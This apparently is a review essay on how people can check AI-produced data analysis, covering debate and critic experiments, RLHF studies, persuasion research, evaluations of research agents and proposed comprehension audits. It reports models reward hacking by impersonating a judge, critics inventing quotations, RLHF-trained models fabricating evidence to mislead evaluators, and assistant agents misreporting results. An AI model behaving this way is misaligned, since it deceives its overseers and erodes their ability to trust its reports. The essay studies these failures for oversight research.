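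| Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. These two factors were either both present or both absent, so the five pairs can't show whether one matters more. The gain also depended on the instructions, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 in the first pair when the prompt was simpler.

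Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. This suggests a simple procedure for data analysis, in which an independent agent criticises each report once and the checker receives both the report and the criticism. Before anyone relies on it, someone would have to test whether the critic is better than the checker at spotting mistakes, using analyses with known mistakes. Earlier studies found that model-written criticism helps people find flaws in summaries and code, though it sometimes describes problems that don't exist.

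Adding judges helps less if they are copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues used instructions to give some judges true beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss the debate. Judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, which may explain part of the difference.

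*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens as the gap in ability grows, which none of the trials above measures. It used four games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success became less likely in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

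### Training against a judge

Judging is harder when the system being judged can learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. The stronger model was rewarded when the judge accepted its solution, so it could earn more reward by getting better at either mathematics or persuasion.

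Without a critic, it learned some of both. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak because, in a real application, nobody would have the correct answers needed to see accuracy falling and know when to stop training.

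The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for disputing them, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every case by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic started inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

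One of their smaller experiments is especially relevant to conclusions that people can't reach themselves. The researchers used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They trained another critic to convince the judge of the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its responses too noisy to learn from. A system may therefore be able to detect that an analysis is wrong, and be rewarded for showing it, but still fail to convince a weaker checker.

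Similar experiments don't all favour debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained models to debate mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

### Training on human approval

Most chatbot developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher ratings from the second. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

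They used questions about long stories and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements. After training, they approved of between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more answers, depending on the task, but the answers were barely more accurate. They also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

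| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Imitated ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Imitated ratings from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program could pass all of them and still be wrong.

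Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, more than 86% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that rated the answers hadn't seen the stories. Since neither model could tell which answers were right, training could reward only answers that sounded right. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

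Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. The conflict also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, although accuracy stayed close to chance. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but some other difference between the two experiments may explain why the original model got worse as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study greatly overstates how much ordinary RLHF does so.

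The human results still have some value, because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever the flaws in the training. The mistakes in the set-up also have a close parallel in data analysis. A reviewer who grades an agent's report without opening the dataset is in the same position as the rating model that never saw the story. If the dataset can't answer the question either, the agent can improve its grade only by writing a more convincing report.

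### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

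Researchers can't score a decision to give to charity after a conversation as right or wrong, so these results don't show that an AI system could get a statistician to accept a false reading of a table as easily as a true one. The statistician can recalculate a figure, while a potential donor mostly has to decide what matters. Debate may also offset some of the danger by giving both sides an equally persuasive advocate, although the judge may still find the wrong answer easier to believe.

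The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying large amounts of information quickly, which is more worrying for people who check data. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. An agent's report can contain forty supporting facts when the reviewer has time to check only three. A limit on length would reduce this advantage, as it did for the critic in the mathematics experiment, but it could also remove the one fact that the reviewer needed.

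Fact-checking resembles judging data more than fundraising does. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people check claims faster but also led them to accept convincing explanations that were wrong.

### Showing the reviewer the logs and code

Besides hearing arguments, a judge could see how the system produced its answer. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI-scientist systems, which carry out research projects from first idea to finished paper. They designed experiments to provoke four kinds of error: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and selecting favourable results after seeing them all. They found several of these errors in two well-known open-source systems. The errors were much easier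 to detect with access to the logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

Suppose an agent tries ten models, looks at how each performs on the test data, and writes a paper about the best one. Every number in the paper may be correct, but a reader can't tell that the agent tried nine other models. The agent's log lists all ten. Balaji and colleagues found that agents' reports do leave out many of the decisions in their code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

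That seems a sensible minimum, and if the problem is an omission, it helps more than another round of argument would. But their experiments covered errors that statisticians already have names for, so a reviewer with the log knew roughly what to look for. A log is less useful when the reviewer can see every step but can't tell whether the steps justify the conclusion. It may also be too long to read, and then the reviewer needs a second AI system to search it and must decide whether to trust that system.

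### From known answers to unknown ones

Every score in these experiments depends on somebody knowing the answer. The experiments therefore can't measure how well the same procedures would work on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is where people would most like to use them.

There is a reasonable argument that the results carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows. The researchers' knowledge of the answers affects only the scoring. The judge doesn't know the answer in either case, and the debaters would follow the same rules. If a procedure works with many subjects and many kinds of judge, it would be odd for it to fail just because nobody can score the result. Researchers can also vary the difference in ability between judge and system to see whether a larger gap gives worse results. Kenton and colleagues add that developers may use each generation of models to judge the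 next. If so, the procedure would have to work only across a series of smaller gaps, like those in the experiments, rather than across the whole gap between people and a superhuman system at once.

If each generation in that chain of judges passes on a few errors that the next one can't detect, they could add up to a large mistake. None of these experiments runs through several generations. Success rates in the oversight games also fell as the supervised system grew stronger, which is another reason for caution.

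Questions with known answers are also an unusual sample, because people must have been able to understand the evidence that settled them. In the story experiments, a sentence in the text often decided the matter, and the judge could read it as soon as a debater quoted it. There may be no such sentence for an interpretation that depends on a concept people lack. Hiding a document from a judge creates a gap that the document can close, so success in closing it is little evidence that the same method would help a judge who could study the whole dataset for a year and still not see the pattern.

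The systems may behave differently too. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, questions that people could check didn't distinguish the truthful reporter from the one that said what a person would believe. An experiment with known answers has the same weakness if the people who supplied those answers share the judge's misconceptions. On a question at the frontier of a science, both debaters might be wrong. These experiments exclude that possibility by giving one debater the right answer or by using tasks with a definite solution.

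*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, tests debate on subjective questions, which have no known answers. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed than when they argued against it. This would be good news if the models' beliefs were usually true, but subjective questions provide no way to check.

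The disagreement is ultimately about whether a false interpretation of unfamiliar data usually contains a smaller error that the checker can recognise. If it does, a critic who finds the error can help, even if the checker understands little of the rest. If the interpretation is wrong only as a whole, or if recognising the error requires a superhuman concept, success on stories and mathematics problems is weak evidence that a critic would help with such data.

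Researchers could test part of this with questions whose answers aren't yet known. They could hold debates about what the viral system ART does, record the judges' verdicts, and score them after laboratory experiments settle the matter. Neither the debaters nor the researchers could have seen the answer beforehand. A meaningful score would require many such questions, all of which a laboratory could eventually answer.

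## Observation of AI analysis in use

Agents already analyse data for working scientists, so researchers can also study how that work turns out. Some have asked experts to grade finished reports, and others have recorded what went wrong.

### How experts graded Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents of the same name that the company Edison Scientific developed. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question, and it works alone for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks at once, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It summarises the results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes about 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes up its main findings and links every statement to the code or paper behind it.

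To measure accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts checked statements about the data by doing a fresh analysis without seeing Kosmos's code, and statements about earlier research by searching the literature. For interpretations, they judged only whether the statement followed reasonably from the results, which they were instructed to assume were correct.

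| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

(The paper gives only the percentages and the total, but no other set of whole numbers fits them.)

Interpretations did worst even though they were judged most leniently. An interpretation could count as accurate even if the numbers behind it were wrong. With a sample of only nineteen, the true accuracy rate could easily be 40% or 75%, but the gap between interpretations and data statements is probably too large to be due to chance.

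Most of the published examples come from a study of mice with cooled brains. In one, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look very strong. In another, certain fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane molecules in the cold mice, 30.6% in the untreated mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this as the brain remodelling its membranes to cope with the cold, but the expert saw no good reason to think the difference mattered. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

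A similar problem may affect one of the paper's seven showcased discoveries, about a DNA variant that seems to protect against type 2 diabetes. Kosmos tested whether any of 12 proteins controlled the five genes near the variant. One protein, ATF3, had a p-value of 0.042, based on two of the genes, and Kosmos included ATF3 in its proposed mechanism. With 12 independent tests and no real effect, there is a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, and Kosmos searched several databases. Unless the p-value was already corrected for multiple tests, it is very weak evidence. The researchers later found independent evidence that one of the genes is involved, but that doesn't show that ATF3 controls it.

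Mitchener and colleagues describe the graders as independent scientists. The paper's list of contributions credits ten co-authors, including one at Edison Scientific, with evaluating Kosmos's output, but doesn't specify whether any of them graded the 102 statements. Graders could initially answer "unsure", but if a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite answer. The published results contain only "supported" and "refuted", so they don't show how many statements the graders couldn't judge. Those statements would probably have included any superhuman interpretations.

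People also influenced which findings Kosmos reported. Collaborators said the number of valuable findings grew steadily with longer runs, up to 20 cycles. But in a study of Alzheimer's disease, the researchers considered the findings after 8 cycles more coherent than those after 35. They wrote new titles and summaries for the earlier findings and had Kosmos produce its final report from them.

A typical account of one discovery contains 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong at the measured error rate. Readers can use the links to check each claim, but the links don't show which ones are wrong. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a run does about four months of expert work, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis, so a person repeating every step at that pace would also need four months. Redoing only the analyses cited in the final reports would take roughly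 50 to 70 hours, which is still a long time to spend checking one night's output.

### Ten attempts at one analysis

*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports more fully on the mistakes an agent made before it got things right. OpenScientist is an open-source system built on Claude Code. (Roberts is also one of the co-authors who evaluated Kosmos.) In the first case study, the system received data on 325 people who had had blood tests and brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. It also received the study's grant application and had to carry out the analysis planned in it.

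OpenScientist and the human analysts identified the same blood marker as the best predictor of amyloid. Roberts and colleagues checked every script and found that the reported results always matched the output. However, they had run the analysis ten times while improving their instructions, and in some runs OpenScientist read empty cells as zeros, so people with no scan result counted as free of amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and took its cut-off for a positive scan from the literature instead of using the study's own.

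Comparing the report with the script wouldn't have revealed any of these errors, because the script did produce those numbers. The researchers found the errors because they knew the study. They then removed the duplicates, wrote more explicit instructions and published the final run. This is good evidence that an agent can carry out a planned analysis under close supervision, but it doesn't show how often a first attempt would be right.

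Another task was to use the proteins in 500 people's blood to predict how long they would live. Half of the people were kept out of the training data, and the model put pairs from that half in the right order of survival 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a model that used only age and sex. People can check this accuracy without understanding the model. OpenScientist also explained which biological processes the proteins might reflect, but the researchers could only show that those explanations agreed with earlier literature. In another case study, OpenScientist passed a negative control by rejecting its own hypotheses when the data were scrambled.

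### Two papers rejected by experts

Checking statements one at a time can miss a failure of the whole argument. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI, then asked an author of each paper to review the agent's result as a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same problem. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors for its experiments.

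Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and supplying code that reproduced their results, but they were much worse at deciding what the experiments meant.

One question was how to detect when a model such as TabPFN, the neural network for tables, receives data unlike those it was trained to handle. The agent tested six measures based on the model's internal workings, found no advantage in any of them, and concluded that nothing inside the model would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". It depends on how thoroughly the agent searched, and the agent had abandoned all its initial approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

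The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. The reviewer could spot errors, as a critic could in the debate experiments, but here the criticism didn't lead to a better conclusion. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognises good research or just rejects everything.

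The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These are fair grounds for scepticism about the study, but the reviewers made specific objections to small or hand-picked datasets, unsupported conclusions and confusing prose. Neither reviewer suggested that the agent had found something too advanced to follow. In a rerun of the TabPFN question, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, though it used a more realistic dataset. Two questions are too few to establish how agents perform across a field, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

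They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive. In five cases, however, an assistant agent made up or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check its assistants' work, caught all five before the final draft.

### Errors that leave no trace

More often, an agent uses real data and ordinary code but makes a mistake that nobody notices. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example from research by Zhou and colleagues. An agent had to calculate the water balance of large river basins from a model that divides the Earth into cells. Some cells are part land and part sea, so each should count in proportion to its land, but the agent left out this weighting.

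Suppose one cell is entirely land and receives 2 mm of rain, while another is one-fifth land and receives 6 mm. The ordinary average is 4 mm, but the average over land is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.2) / 1.2, or about 2.7 mm. The agent's error was much smaller than in this example. Its figures were within a few per cent of the correct ones, so the finished chart looked right. The data description it had received contained the necessary information, and its code ran without an error message.

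Kuznetsov and colleagues also collected 28 incidents from four agent systems their own group operates. In one, an agent found the right file of cell areas but didn't use it. In another, an agent lost access to the high-resolution version of a climate model and used a different version. It logged the change accurately, but the set of simulations no longer represented the same thing.

A third agent calculated future warming by subtracting a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's forecast. If the model always runs one degree too warm and predicts two degrees of warming, this method gives three. The agent should have subtracted the same model's simulation of the past, which would have cancelled the constant error. A reviewer caught the mistake. Checking the two datasets separately would not have revealed it, because both were correct.

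Kuznetsov and colleagues don't report how many analyses the four systems completed without trouble, so the 28 incidents can't be turned into an error rate. They are more useful as a guide to what a reviewer should look for. All three examples involve knowledge that an experienced climate scientist would apply without being asked. People make such mistakes too, but an agent can repeat one across a thousand analyses before anyone notices.

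One remedy is to restrict agents to tools that experts have already tested. In the evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, this raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from about 5% to 82%. There were only seven tasks, and the starting figure was low partly because an answer had to match the expert's exactly, but the improvement is still large. Restricting an agent to approved tools makes its work easier to trust, but it also limits the agent to methods that people have already thought of, which leaves less room for an original interpretation.

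### Review inside AI laboratories

Agents are starting to do AI research at AI companies. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Under the company's definition, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, under a person's supervision. The person also corrects and approves the work, but could approve it without understanding it.

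Much automated research avoids the problem of expert judgement by using tasks that can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used such tasks to study faults such as deception and flattery. Kirgis and colleagues list another example, in which agents tried to train a stronger model using supervision from a weaker one and reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison. People can check such results without following every step. But a better score supports a conclusion about safety only if the test measures the right thing, which people can't determine from the score alone.

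When there is no reliable score, someone has to read the work. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that an automated system called FARS produced more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or nearly ten a day. If an expert needed a full day to review each paper, keeping up would take ten experts. Pal and Mueller built charts to help people choose which papers to read. They relied partly on scores from an automated reviewer, but it gave about three-quarters of the 103 papers they studied between 5 and 6, so the scores were little help in choosing among those papers.

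Bodkin and colleagues found signs of the same pressure in leading open-source AI projects. Up to June 2026, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell, and code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line. This is suggestive, but comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to criticise, or discuss the code elsewhere. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies' private ones.

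People inside AI companies describe something similar. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" said that staff now have little choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output, whereas people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier. Nobody has surveyed how many of their colleagues would agree.

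This evidence generally supports the argument by Bodkin and colleagues that people will run out of time to check AI output before it exceeds expert understanding. The experts who graded Kosmos could resolve most claims by doing their own analysis, and climate scientists could explain the mistakes in the climate studies. It is weaker evidence of how long this will last, because relying on experts to identify errors will mostly turn up errors that experts can understand.

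Reliance on AI may also make people worse at checking it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. People who review an agent's work need to be able to read and debug code. The experiments suggest that companies may struggle to train the next generation of reviewers if beginners hand too much of their work to AI. They don't show that experienced analysts lose skills they already have, because the participants were learning something new.

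### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Suppose a team's agents have concluded that a new training method makes a model less deceptive, and the company wants to use the method in its next release.

Outside auditors, who have worked inside the company long enough to know its systems, first choose a project to examine. They might choose it at random, because it is important, or because few people seem to have reviewed its code. They study the code, data and records without telling the team. They then schedule a meeting with the team, too soon for its members to learn everything from scratch.

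The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last 90 minutes. Team members may use an AI assistant to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must explain what they understood when they accepted the result, and disclose anything they learned later. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone can answer each important one. The auditors ask follow-up questions to detect rehearsed answers.

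The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the research process |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The auditors then grade the team as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A team with a conditional pass gets a deadline for filling a less important gap. If the team fails, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release systems and force the company to withdraw affected ones. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place while they do. Individuals wouldn't face disciplinary action, because the audit is supposed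 to encourage them to admit what they don't know.

A fairly small number of random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same probability. Finding one failure doesn't identify the others, so a single dangerous project could still go undetected.

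The three levels matter a great deal for interpreting data. The team would need to know in depth how the agents ran the experiment, but would only have to show "due consideration" when analysing the results. It would not need to know more about the root causes of a model's behaviour than the rest of the industry, which knows very little. The team could pass without knowing whether the new method had made the model more honest or better at hiding its deception. A stricter rule would stop most AI research, since nobody can fully explain these models, but the lenient rule does not require the team to answer the question on which the safety of the release might depend.

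### Whether to require understanding

The best argument for these audits is that a company could no longer count a person's approval as oversight if the person had no idea what they were approving. The audits might also change behaviour before anyone failed one, because people who may later have to explain an agent's analysis have a good reason to read it when they receive it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less blindly on automation.

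An analyst who understood OpenScientist's treatment of empty cells would probably have seen the problem at once. But a team could explain every step of an analysis and still accept its mistaken interpretation of the results. Auditors may notice some of these mistakes while preparing, but the grade measures only how well the team understands the analysis.

The audits would also require auditors with the expertise of senior researchers, months of access to confidential work, and time to study each project before the meeting. Teams would have to slow down enough to understand what their agents had done, losing some of the speed that made the agents worth using. If an expert left, the remaining team might have to rebuild that person's knowledge within two months or stop extending the work. If only one company accepted these delays, it could fall behind its competitors, so it would have a strong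 incentive to keep the standard low.

A deeper objection is that people shouldn't have to understand an analysis to rely on it. London argues that careful testing can justify using a medical treatment nobody can explain, and the same reasoning applies to a well-tested data analysis. A strict audit would block a correct conclusion that nobody on the team could understand. That is acceptable when the conclusion is that a powerful model is safe to release, since a mistake may be impossible to reverse. It is much harder to justify for a medical test that has already proved accurate in several hospitals.

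Bodkin and colleagues don't report a trial of comprehension audits, so nobody knows how well the audits would work or how quickly people would learn to pass them without understanding much. A company could find out by randomly assigning some teams to face audits, planting a few known errors in the analyses all teams' agents produce, and checking whether audited teams catch more of them than unaudited teams. It could also measure how much the audits slow teams down.
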